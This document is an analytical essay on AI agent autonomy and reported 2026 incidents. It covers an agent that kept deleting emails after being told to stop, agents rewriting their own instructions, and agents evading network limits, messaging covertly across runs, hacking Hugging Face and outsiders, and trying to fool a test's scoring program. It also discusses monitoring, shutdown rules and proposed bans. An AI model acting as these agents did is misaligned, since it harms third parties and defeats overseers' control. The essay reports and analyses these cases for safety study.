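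Yue's screenshots show that she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then told it three times in the next three minutes to stop. It carried on, and one of its notes read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, the agent deleted hundreds of emails and Yue had to intervene physically.

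Compaction could explain why the agent began deleting emails without permission, but not why it continued after Yue told it to stop. Another user suspected that the agent had other instructions to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had removed all such instructions she could find but might have missed something. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the agent's complete files and logs. The case shows a weakness in raising autonomy by stages, since a trial on a small inbox could not reveal a fault that appeared only in a large one.

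In a second reported failure, an agent changed its own configuration. The website Live in the Future describes an OpenClaw-style agent called Hazel, whose SOUL.md file changed 14 times in 30 days. The owner made two of the changes, and Hazel made the other twelve without being asked. It added rules and altered limits on its responses in steps too small to attract attention. Hazel found the pattern only after it began comparing the file with the previous day's version at the start of each session.

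The first-hand source is a post by Hazel itself, which is weak evidence because a language model can invent a plausible history and an owner can tell an agent what to write. If the post is accurate, Hazel is a real example of an agent rewriting its own instructions, like the agent in the invented shop.

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) documents a different case with system logs and copies of the changed files. A second agent told the deployed agent not to install a tool. The deployed agent acknowledged the message but went ahead and tried to run an installation command as the computer's administrator. It also replaced the 17 entries in its list of skills, the add-on instructions it could use, with 107 others. Its configuration contained guidelines to ask first, but no rule specifically about installing software.

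The administrator command failed because the agent lacked permission. The guidelines to ask first could not block a command, since they were only text that the model might not follow. After the incident, the agent's operators added a mandatory "zero tolerance" rule on system changes, but this was also text in a configuration file. A limit on the agent's permissions would apply even if the model ignored its instructions.

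Outsiders can change an agent's files as well. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* describes how Cisco researchers put malicious instructions into Claude Code's memory file in March 2026, which changed the agent's behaviour in later sessions and projects. The paper argues that even a once trustworthy agent must be re-evaluated as its files change. It proposes a protocol that lets one agent evaluate changes to another's files through a trusted intermediary, without human intervention.

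Restoring one file may not be enough, because the agent may have stored memories while the altered version was in force. *Layered Mutability* (2026) sets up a small experiment to isolate this effect, comparing four agents: one with its original self-description, one with an edited description, one that has also built up memories under the edited description, and one that keeps those memories after the original description is restored. If the last agent behaves differently from the first, the memories are responsible. Reports such as Hazel's lack this comparison, so readers cannot tell how much of a change came from the edits and how much from new tasks, new memories or an updated model.

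### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, and where humans are welcome "to observe", according to its homepage. Willison shows that an owner signs an agent up by telling it to read and follow a page of instructions. Each agent has an owner who chose its instructions and source material, so the site does not show what agents do when left to themselves, even though it looks as if it does.

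*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the novelty on the site is due to the owners. The researchers started with 13.5 million posts and comments written between January and June 2026 and selected 30,076 agents that posted regularly. They used a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between texts. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and unrelated posts by two users of Reddit, a discussion site for people, are about 0.89 apart.

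Agents scored much lower than Reddit users on both diversity and distinctiveness. An agent's diversity is the average distance between every pair of texts it wrote in a week. Its distinctiveness is the average distance from each of its texts to the five most similar texts by other agents.

| Measure | Moltbook agents | Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of one author's texts in a week | 0.49 | 0.79 |
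| Distance from the most similar texts by others | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The agents' behaviour also drifted. Their diversity fell by about 0.013 a week on average over their first four weeks, while Reddit users' diversity did not fall. Older agents were also less diverse than younger ones in the same week, so a change affecting the whole site cannot explain the decline. Agents grew slightly more similar to one another too, though the evidence for this is weaker. Diversity fell in 65% of the agents observed for at least four weeks, but the fall was statistically significant in only 13%.

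Some agents narrowed less than others, and about one in eight ranked in the top fifth on both measures. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 to find out what might explain the differences. Among owners of more diverse agents, 69% said originality was one of the qualities they judged their agent by, compared with 39% of the others. The two groups adjusted their agents about equally often, but among owners who had made changes, 39% of the first group had most recently altered the model settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 6% of the second.

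One owner broadened his agent's subject from food affordability to finance after its replies became repetitive. Another avoided giving his agent a narrow task and discussed books and culture with it at length. His agent ranked above almost 99% of the others for diversity. An agent whose owner used it for structured investment analysis, and wanted points he had not thought of, also ranked that high, so a set purpose does not always prevent varied output.

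Some of the novelty may have come from the agents. One owner supplied theology, an invented religion and facts about slugs, and was surprised by themes he had never mentioned. But Lai and colleagues cannot say how much of the novelty came from agents and how much from owners, because they chose interviewees by how novel their agents were, did not assign owners a way of running their agents, and could not separate the owners' influence from that of the different underlying models. Moltbook also doesn't record whether a person wrote or edited a post. And a text can be far from its neighbours because of its topic or length, even if it contains no new idea.

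### Counting failures

Individual cases cannot show how common failures are, so some researchers have tried to collect them systematically. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for screenshots and shared transcripts in which an AI system acted against its user's wishes or concealed what it was doing. They gathered 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026, used language models to filter and score them, and found 698 separate incidents, including Yue's. The table gives four of their examples.

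| Restriction on the agent | What the agent reportedly did |
|---|---|
| Its owner had revoked its access to Discord, a chat service | Used another agent's account to keep posting |
| It was in a mode that allowed planning only | Started a second agent that could edit files, and had it make the changes |
| It could not delete files | Found a way to delete them that the block did not cover |
| It could not publish code without permission | Sent code directly to a live product |

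Most of the examples look like agents breaking a restriction to finish a task, as in the shutdown experiments. Few suggest that the agent had chosen an unrelated goal for itself. Shaffer Shane and colleagues judged most of the harm to be minor or recoverable, and found no catastrophic incident. One exception to the minor harm was a coding agent that was told to clear a cache and deleted an entire drive of photographs and client work. But the evidence is often weak. Screenshots can be faked, and 516 of the 698 incidents received the lowest qualifying score, which allowed for partial evidence or minor misbehaviour.

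The monthly count rose from 65 incidents to 319, or 4.9 times, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7 times. Agents may have become more likely to misbehave, but more people may also have been using them, or users may have posted better evidence. The count needs a denominator:

rate of reported incidents = reported incidents / number of agent sessions

The rate would have risen about 1.6 times if the number of sessions had tripled over the period, and fallen slightly if it had grown fivefold. The actual number of sessions is unknown, but OpenClaw first appeared during this period, and Anthropic reported that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone. Few people post screenshots of agents working correctly, and the count also omits deceptions that users never noticed.

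Developers hold much better records, but they decide what to release. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, some from tests and others from real use. Twenty-one come from reports that Anthropic published about its own models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The counts depend on how much each company disclosed as well as on how its agents behaved, and METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept private or failed to catch.

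## Capability tests in which agents left their limits

The most serious failures that AI developers have disclosed happened during tests of what agents could do. The evaluators had removed some of the usual safeguards and allowed a lot of time to see each model's full ability. In several of these tests in 2026, agents broke into the computers of organizations that had no part in the test.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

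A September 2026 brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's hacking tests and training got past network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI had intended to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

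Most of the damage came from a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they will need on release. OpenAI therefore left off many of the protections in its customers' versions.

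The agents were free to take any steps towards the flag, and those most involved in the incident used an unusually large amount of reasoning. But OpenAI had intended to tightly limit the actions available to them, and they had no permission to use the internet or contact one another. They could use an internal service for installing software, which all the test machines shared, and they found ways to leave messages there and to reach the internet through it.

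| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| July 4–8 | Heavy use by agents brings down the shared service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages, and agents soon start a new message board |
| July 10–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its servers |
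| July 13–19 | Agents turn to OpenAI's own network and gain administrator control of a group of research computers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reports the break-in |
| July 19–21 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents. It connects them to Hugging Face the next day and then discloses its involvement |

An internal team at OpenAI had noticed the messages and some of the internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with the July outage did not know how significant these were. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they were not running on the tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

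The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) quotes one of them, Ajeya Cotra of METR, as saying that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and 700 of them had worked together to attack Hugging Face. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), one agent led the attack and the others followed. At most six considered alerting a human,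 and none did.

At first OpenAI indicated that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test, but the outside investigators found that the agents already had a way to get the answers. After reading about ExploitGym online, the agents had concluded that the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained each flag by the intended method. Most of those that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the scoring program's code so that they could fool it. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. Many agents had the correct flag days before they stopped, and could not have improved their scores by continuing.

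In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares the agents to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that might expose them and try to replace it.

The difficulty of the test contributed to the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that some tried riskier methods as they reasoned for longer. Earlier training had probably made this worse. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the training process rewarded them for it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did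 not intend.

People had set the goal, and the agents chose means that nobody had authorized. The incident is evidence about letting agents choose their actions and intermediate steps, much more than about letting them choose their goals. It also gives the argument about instrumental goals some support from outside a staged experiment, because agents that only had to find a flag started collecting passwords, access and computing time.

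Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered information or access for what they called the "collective". A few used up their remaining computing allowance to help the others. This comes closer to adopting a new goal, though the group had formed to pass the test. The investigators wrote that the agents' motives varied and were sometimes unclear.

The agents also influenced one another. One wrote that it should not damage real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization and continued. Other agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical and refused to join. Agents with the same training could evidently either take part or refuse, depending partly on what they read.

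The investigators had six days at OpenAI to study more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that they did not think that agent had deceived them but could not confirm this. They concentrated on July 7 to 13, so they did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which several researchers told NPR was the more worrying part.

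### Anthropic's tests and the British evaluation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems. A longer assessment that Anthropic (2026) published in September added a fourth. In August, the British institute AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that agents had targeted real people and organizations during one of its hacking tests.

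| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Left open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| Extent | About 1,200 agents | 7 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Cooperation between agents | Extensive | None found | Some agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left |
| How it came to light | A security alert, more than a week after the break-in began | A search of old records | A security alert, three days after the first such action |

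In all four of Anthropic's cases, an outside company had built the test, and the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it realized the accounts were real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

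Anthropic first thought that Claude had believed it was in a simulation, because its written reasoning repeatedly described one. The company withdrew this explanation after running Mythos 5 again from various points in the record. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the surrounding story, were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task.

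AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. Some of AISI's prompts had misled agents into thinking the task had no permitted solution, which may have encouraged them to look for one outside their limits. But agents also exceeded their limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

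### Pauses and new rules at OpenAI

OpenAI used a two-week pause in August to strengthen its test environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that a significant number of projects had to wait until the company moved them to more secure systems.

On September 20, another agent got past its network restrictions. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes a training task in which the agent had to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

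OpenAI had already written a safety case for this training, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI admitted that the safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. It then stopped all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to October 1, after an 11-day pause.

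The rules have since become stricter. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder to anticipate than that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI announced in October that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access, citing the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and network security.

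OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets separate requirements for research, staff use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on these rules, says a training job now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It says staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) says OpenAI now also monitors all internal use of its models with tools.

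A 35-second halt is much faster than one that takes two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. In July, most of the delay came before the order, because OpenAI took more than a week to notice the attack. The wider monitoring may therefore matter more than the faster halt. These rules mainly restrict what an agent can reach and how long it can act unnoticed, and the agent can still choose its own steps inside the test.

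### A warning about capability or a security failure

Cotra thinks the attack on Hugging Face was far more serious than earlier cases of cheating. In a passage NPR quotes, she wrote that, compared with cases from six months before, it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The percentage is her judgement of how far agents' behaviour has moved, not a measured probability. She argues that better test environments alone are a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in another six months and will look just as hard for holes if they have the same motives. On this view, developers have to learn how to train models that are not inclined to cheat.

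Glyn Moody, who wrote the Techdirt article, also treats the incidents as worrying, but he objects to calling the agents "rogue", which he considers an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and hides more important issues. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) go further in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the system did what its makers had built it to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts were the logical result because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced few rules. They also warn against reading a model's written reasoning as a record of intentions, since the model is producing text that is plausible given its training and input. They want the law to hold companies liable, and see talk of uncontrollable agents as a distraction from this.

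Much of the evidence supports the critics. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. In the original test, the company had left those protections off and had not run its monitors. It had also not followed up the signs in May. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

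A security failure explains how the agents could get out, but it doesn't fully explain why they then attacked outsiders. The refusals on the message board show that the training could produce responses other than attacking. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, points out in the same article that similar behaviour has appeared at several companies that all have enormous financial reasons to prevent it. In Anthropic's simulated copies of the incidents, its newer models still did serious harm in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

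The warning against describing models in human terms is sound, and Anthropic's experience supports it. The company had taken Claude's statements about a simulation to reflect what Claude believed. Yet the more careful analysis made the behaviour look worse. Even without words like "motive", a reader can expect these models to take unapproved routes when they have an almost impossible task and plenty of time.

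The two sides therefore disagree mostly about which remedy will last. The UN panel's position is compatible with both views. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, calls neglected security the default interpretation and the immediate lesson. The panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The September escape somewhat favours Cotra's view because it followed weeks of work on containment, but it also involved an ordinary gap in a filter and a failed shutdown. Her case will be much stronger if such escapes continue after companies have fixed errors of this kind.

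### Whether a safer test would have been enough

These incidents are a real example of the circular problem in testing, where evaluators need to know how capable an agent is before they can choose safeguards for the test that measures its capability. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In terms of the invented trial discussed earlier, it kept using an old estimate of the chance that containment would fail.

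OpenAI found abilities that its test was not designed to measure. Agents could combine several previously unknown security flaws, coordinate across runs that should have been separate, and keep working for days. This supports the claim that agents left free to act reveal abilities nobody thought to test. But some of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to the trial. The test's official results also became less reliable, because a flag obtained by cheating is weak evidence of whether an agent can solve the task.

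OpenAI could have learned some of this much more safely. The first messages and the first unauthorized internet access came more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so a closer look in May might have exposed the main problem when there was far less harm to undo. OpenAI could also have run a test on a sealed network with decoy companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which another language model simulated the result of every action. The researchers had deliberately trained the tested model badly, and it broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outsiders without putting any real computer at risk.

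Anthropic designed that simulation after the incidents, when it knew what to look for. Nothing in its tests before release had led it to expect misbehaviour this severe, and it had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic is also cautious about applying simulation results to real systems, because its newer models took harmful actions in simulations only after stating that the environment was simulated. A sealed test would probably have shown that the agents were willing to break rules. Showing how they would organize would have required a test with a shared service and over a thousand agents, and it is less certain that anyone would have built one that large.

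Anthropic now asks its testing partners to keep hacking tests offline by default, to first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to confirm that every task has a solution. The prompt should also tell the model not to use the internet, instead of stating that it has no access, which may be false. These precautions make most tests only slightly less realistic. Evaluators would still face a hard choice when the ability they want to measure depends on the live internet.

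### What can be learned from a few severe cases

These cases show that agents can break into other organizations outside invented scenarios, which a sceptic could still deny before 2026. The evidence is much stronger than the screenshots behind many reports from ordinary use, because companies kept records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The cases do not prove that an agent could escape all human control. OpenAI and AISI each stopped the activity once they found it, although the UN panel cautions that this is no assurance about more capable agents. Anthropic found its cases only after the runs had ended.

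A few cases can also reveal a mechanism, especially if researchers can rerun them with one thing changed. The clearest example is Anthropic's badly trained model, which researchers trained on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating and then compared with the same model before that training. Only the retrained version misbehaved to such a degree in the simulations, which is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of attack. It does not establish that rewarding cheating was also the cause at OpenAI, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause for what Mythos 5 did.

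How often such things happen is a different matter. Anthropic's figures give wildly different answers depending on what one counts.

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs with a break-in, among hacking tests where Claude might have had internet access | 6 of about 141,000, or 1 in 23,500 |
| Runs with a break-in, among all the records in the wider search | 7 of about 481 million, or 1 in 69 million |
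| Severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 in a simulated copy of a flawed test | About 80% of runs |

The low rates come from collections in which most agents had no opportunity to attack anyone, and the high rate comes from a test that recreates the conditions of a known failure. None of them measures how often this happens when customers use Claude at work, where Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely.

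AISI's numbers look more useful because AISI knows how many runs it made. Agents exceeded their limits in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were not independent either. Many of them might never have attacked without the message board, so for estimating frequency they are closer to one event than to 700.

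The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to track these incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Even a fuller list would not show how often such incidents happen unless companies also published how many comparable runs ended without one.

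## What experts, companies, governments and the public conclude

People who know the record of the 2026 incidents still disagree about how much freedom to give AI systems. Some would ban certain kinds of system, some would extend freedom in steps, and others would rely on ordinary security and oppose special controls. Much of the disagreement is about what to do while nobody knows exactly how capable a system is.

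### Two proposals for a ban

Mitchell and colleagues oppose fully autonomous agents. They examined 14 values that researchers and companies raise when discussing agents, such as efficiency, privacy and safety, and considered how the benefits and risks for each change as a model controls more of a program. More autonomy can improve or reduce efficiency, because an accurate agent saves its user more time but a chain of errors can take a long time to trace and repair. For privacy, security and safety, they found that more autonomy mainly adds risk, and that steps that look safe individually can combine into something harmful.

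"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" cites a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The warning computers were not AI agents, so the episode supports keeping people in charge of irreversible decisions more than it supports a rule about which programs may write code.

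Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy, but this is hard to reconcile with their view that an accurate system becomes more useful as its autonomy grows. They could answer that today's successful coding agents aren't fully autonomous because they work in sandboxes, but such limits failed in OpenAI's tests. Some people want autonomous systems to help end hunger or climate change, and Mitchell and colleagues reply that even a very general AI could do this work under some human control.

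Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose a different ban, aimed at long-term planning agents, which choose actions for their effects far in the future. Such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if they might otherwise interfere with its plans. Cohen and colleagues think tests of a sufficiently capable agent are unlikely to expose this tendency, so they would forbid developers to build one and would strictly control the resources needed to do so. The ban follows from the circular problem in testing, because a test result can't justify giving permission if no safe test can reveal the danger.

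The two bans cover different systems. A weak agent that writes and runs its own scripts without limits would violate Mitchell and colleagues' ban but not Cohen and colleagues'. A very capable planner restricted to a short list of prepared functions would violate only Cohen and colleagues' ban.

Cohen and colleagues rely on the argument about instrumental goals, which is weak as a forecast for ordinary agents but stronger for agents with a real chance of gaining control, the kind they want to ban. Such a ban would be difficult to apply because a regulator would have to judge what counts as "sufficiently capable" before the agent exists. Controls on computing power are an obvious substitute, but Davidson and colleagues found that better tools and scaffolds can make a system much more capable after training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued their aims for days, so a regulator would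 also have to decide whether companies have already built what the proposal forbids.

### The scientific panels

Experts cited in *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, an announcement by the German AI research centre DFKI, say that poor reliability can become a major problem in agents because people have less control over their actions. DFKI's head advised on the report.

The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), prepared by 40 experts for the United Nations, found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions and no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It also found growing evidence that agents sometimes disobey. The panel described benefits of agents too, such as automated chemistry laboratories that speed up the discovery of materials more than tenfold. A blanket ban would give up some of these benefits.

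The panel describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, they may be too late to act. The panel's mandate prevents it from prescribing policy, so it does not say how much autonomy governments should allow. Extending autonomy in stages is one way to respond to the dilemma, if someone has the authority to stop the process.

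The report came out on July 1, less than two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in made the report's warning about disobedience more persuasive. The panel also cites laboratory tests in which systems broke safety instructions "to avoid being shut down". That evidence now looks weaker, because the later shutdown experiments point more to conflicting instructions than to a wish to survive.

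The panel's leaders used stronger language than the report. In a United Nations press release (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. The lack of a guarantee is a reason for caution, but it does not show how likely the harm is. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, UN secretary-general António Guterres told governments "do not wait".

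Bengio also led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, co-wrote the proposal to ban long-term planning agents and helped develop the non-agentic Scientist AI. Many other experts worked on the two international reports, but the four works are not all independent confirmation of the same concern.

### The case against special controls

Richard Sutton, who argued alongside Silver that AI must learn from its own experience, also opposes central control of AI. In *The future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, he draws a parallel between AI and human politics, saying that in both, people should avoid centralized control based on fear and seek decentralized cooperation. He sees AI as the inevitable next step in the development of the universe and wants people to welcome it with courage and pride.

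Sutton uses "decentralized cooperation" to mean people or machines pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of centralized control of AI* reports that he compared controls on AI to controls on human populations, such as speech restrictions and tariffs, and that he rejects the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence.

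A central authority that decided which goals every AI system could have would hold enormous power and might misuse it. The UN panel partly shares this worry, warning that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries could help authoritarian governments. But people also cooperate because there are laws and courts, and because no individual is much stronger than everyone else. Sutton's parallel leaves out what would do the same for AI systems that are far more capable than people or can run in thousands of copies. The agents on OpenAI's message board cooperated without central direction, and their cooperation harmed Hugging Face. The arrival of powerful AI also would not be good merely because it was inevitable.

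The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt the forecasts of catastrophe, but human control is central to their position. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but spread slowly. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world, and argue that people can limit its power without limiting its capability.

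Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI systems without perfectly aligning them or approving every action. Engineers already have other methods, such as giving a program only the permissions it needs, monitoring it, auditing it and building in automatic stops. They also expect companies to keep agents under control for commercial reasons, since an agent that makes costly mistakes is a poor product. They favor policies that help society withstand failures over those that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

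The 2026 incidents, which came after the essay, support much of this advice, because tighter permissions and better monitoring would probably have prevented the worst of them. But OpenAI's agents also gained access that nobody had granted, so the people in charge did not fully decide how much power the agents had. The commercial argument is also weaker for a company's internal tests, because customers cannot refuse to buy an agent that is misbehaving in a laboratory.

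### Why METR judged the risk to be low

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without being noticed. It also argues that severe misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

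Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July, mainly because its models had limited capabilities and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

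The review was relatively quick, and the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing, and its feedback did not change their conclusions.

The reason for a low rating affects how long the rating lasts. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a model is capable of causing it, attempts it and gets past the safeguards. The table gives invented chances for two developers, before and after each trains a model that is certainly capable.

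| | Capable | Attempts it | Safeguards fail | Overall risk | Risk with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer relying on limited capability | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Developer relying on alignment and safeguards | 50% | 2% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Both developers can truthfully report the same low risk today, but with the new model the first developer's risk rises a hundredfold, while the second's only doubles. Even doubling understates the second developer's increase, because a more capable model is also more likely to defeat the safeguards. METR's review suggests that Anthropic was closer to the first developer in July.

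A developer in that position needs a good estimate of what its system can do, but METR has had trouble providing one. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and the tasks were too few and too easy to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgment partly on earlier trends and a little extra information from Anthropic. It had also seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success.

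Those weaknesses are reassuring about automated research, but less so about other kinds of harm. In one of Anthropic's hacking tests, the same model uploaded harmful software to a public code library, and it didn't need to carry out any such research project to do so. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had also reported that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

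METR had much more access when it examined the risk that AI could speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

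Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, writes in a personal capacity that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor can check whether a company followed a standard, but Cotra thinks the field does not yet have standards good enough to audit against. She also reports that some researchers and industry leaders now consider the risk of losing control urgent enough to justify slowing AI development soon.

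### Rules that tie permission to evidence

A company or government can make an agent's freedom depend on evidence about its capability or safety. How much protection such a rule gives depends partly on when it takes effect, as the table shows.

| Rule or proposal | What it does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues' ban | Forbids sufficiently capable long-term planning agents | Before anyone builds the agent |
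| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Requires safeguards during development | After a model reaches the threshold, but before release |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Explain why the company considers the risk acceptable | Largely after models are in use |
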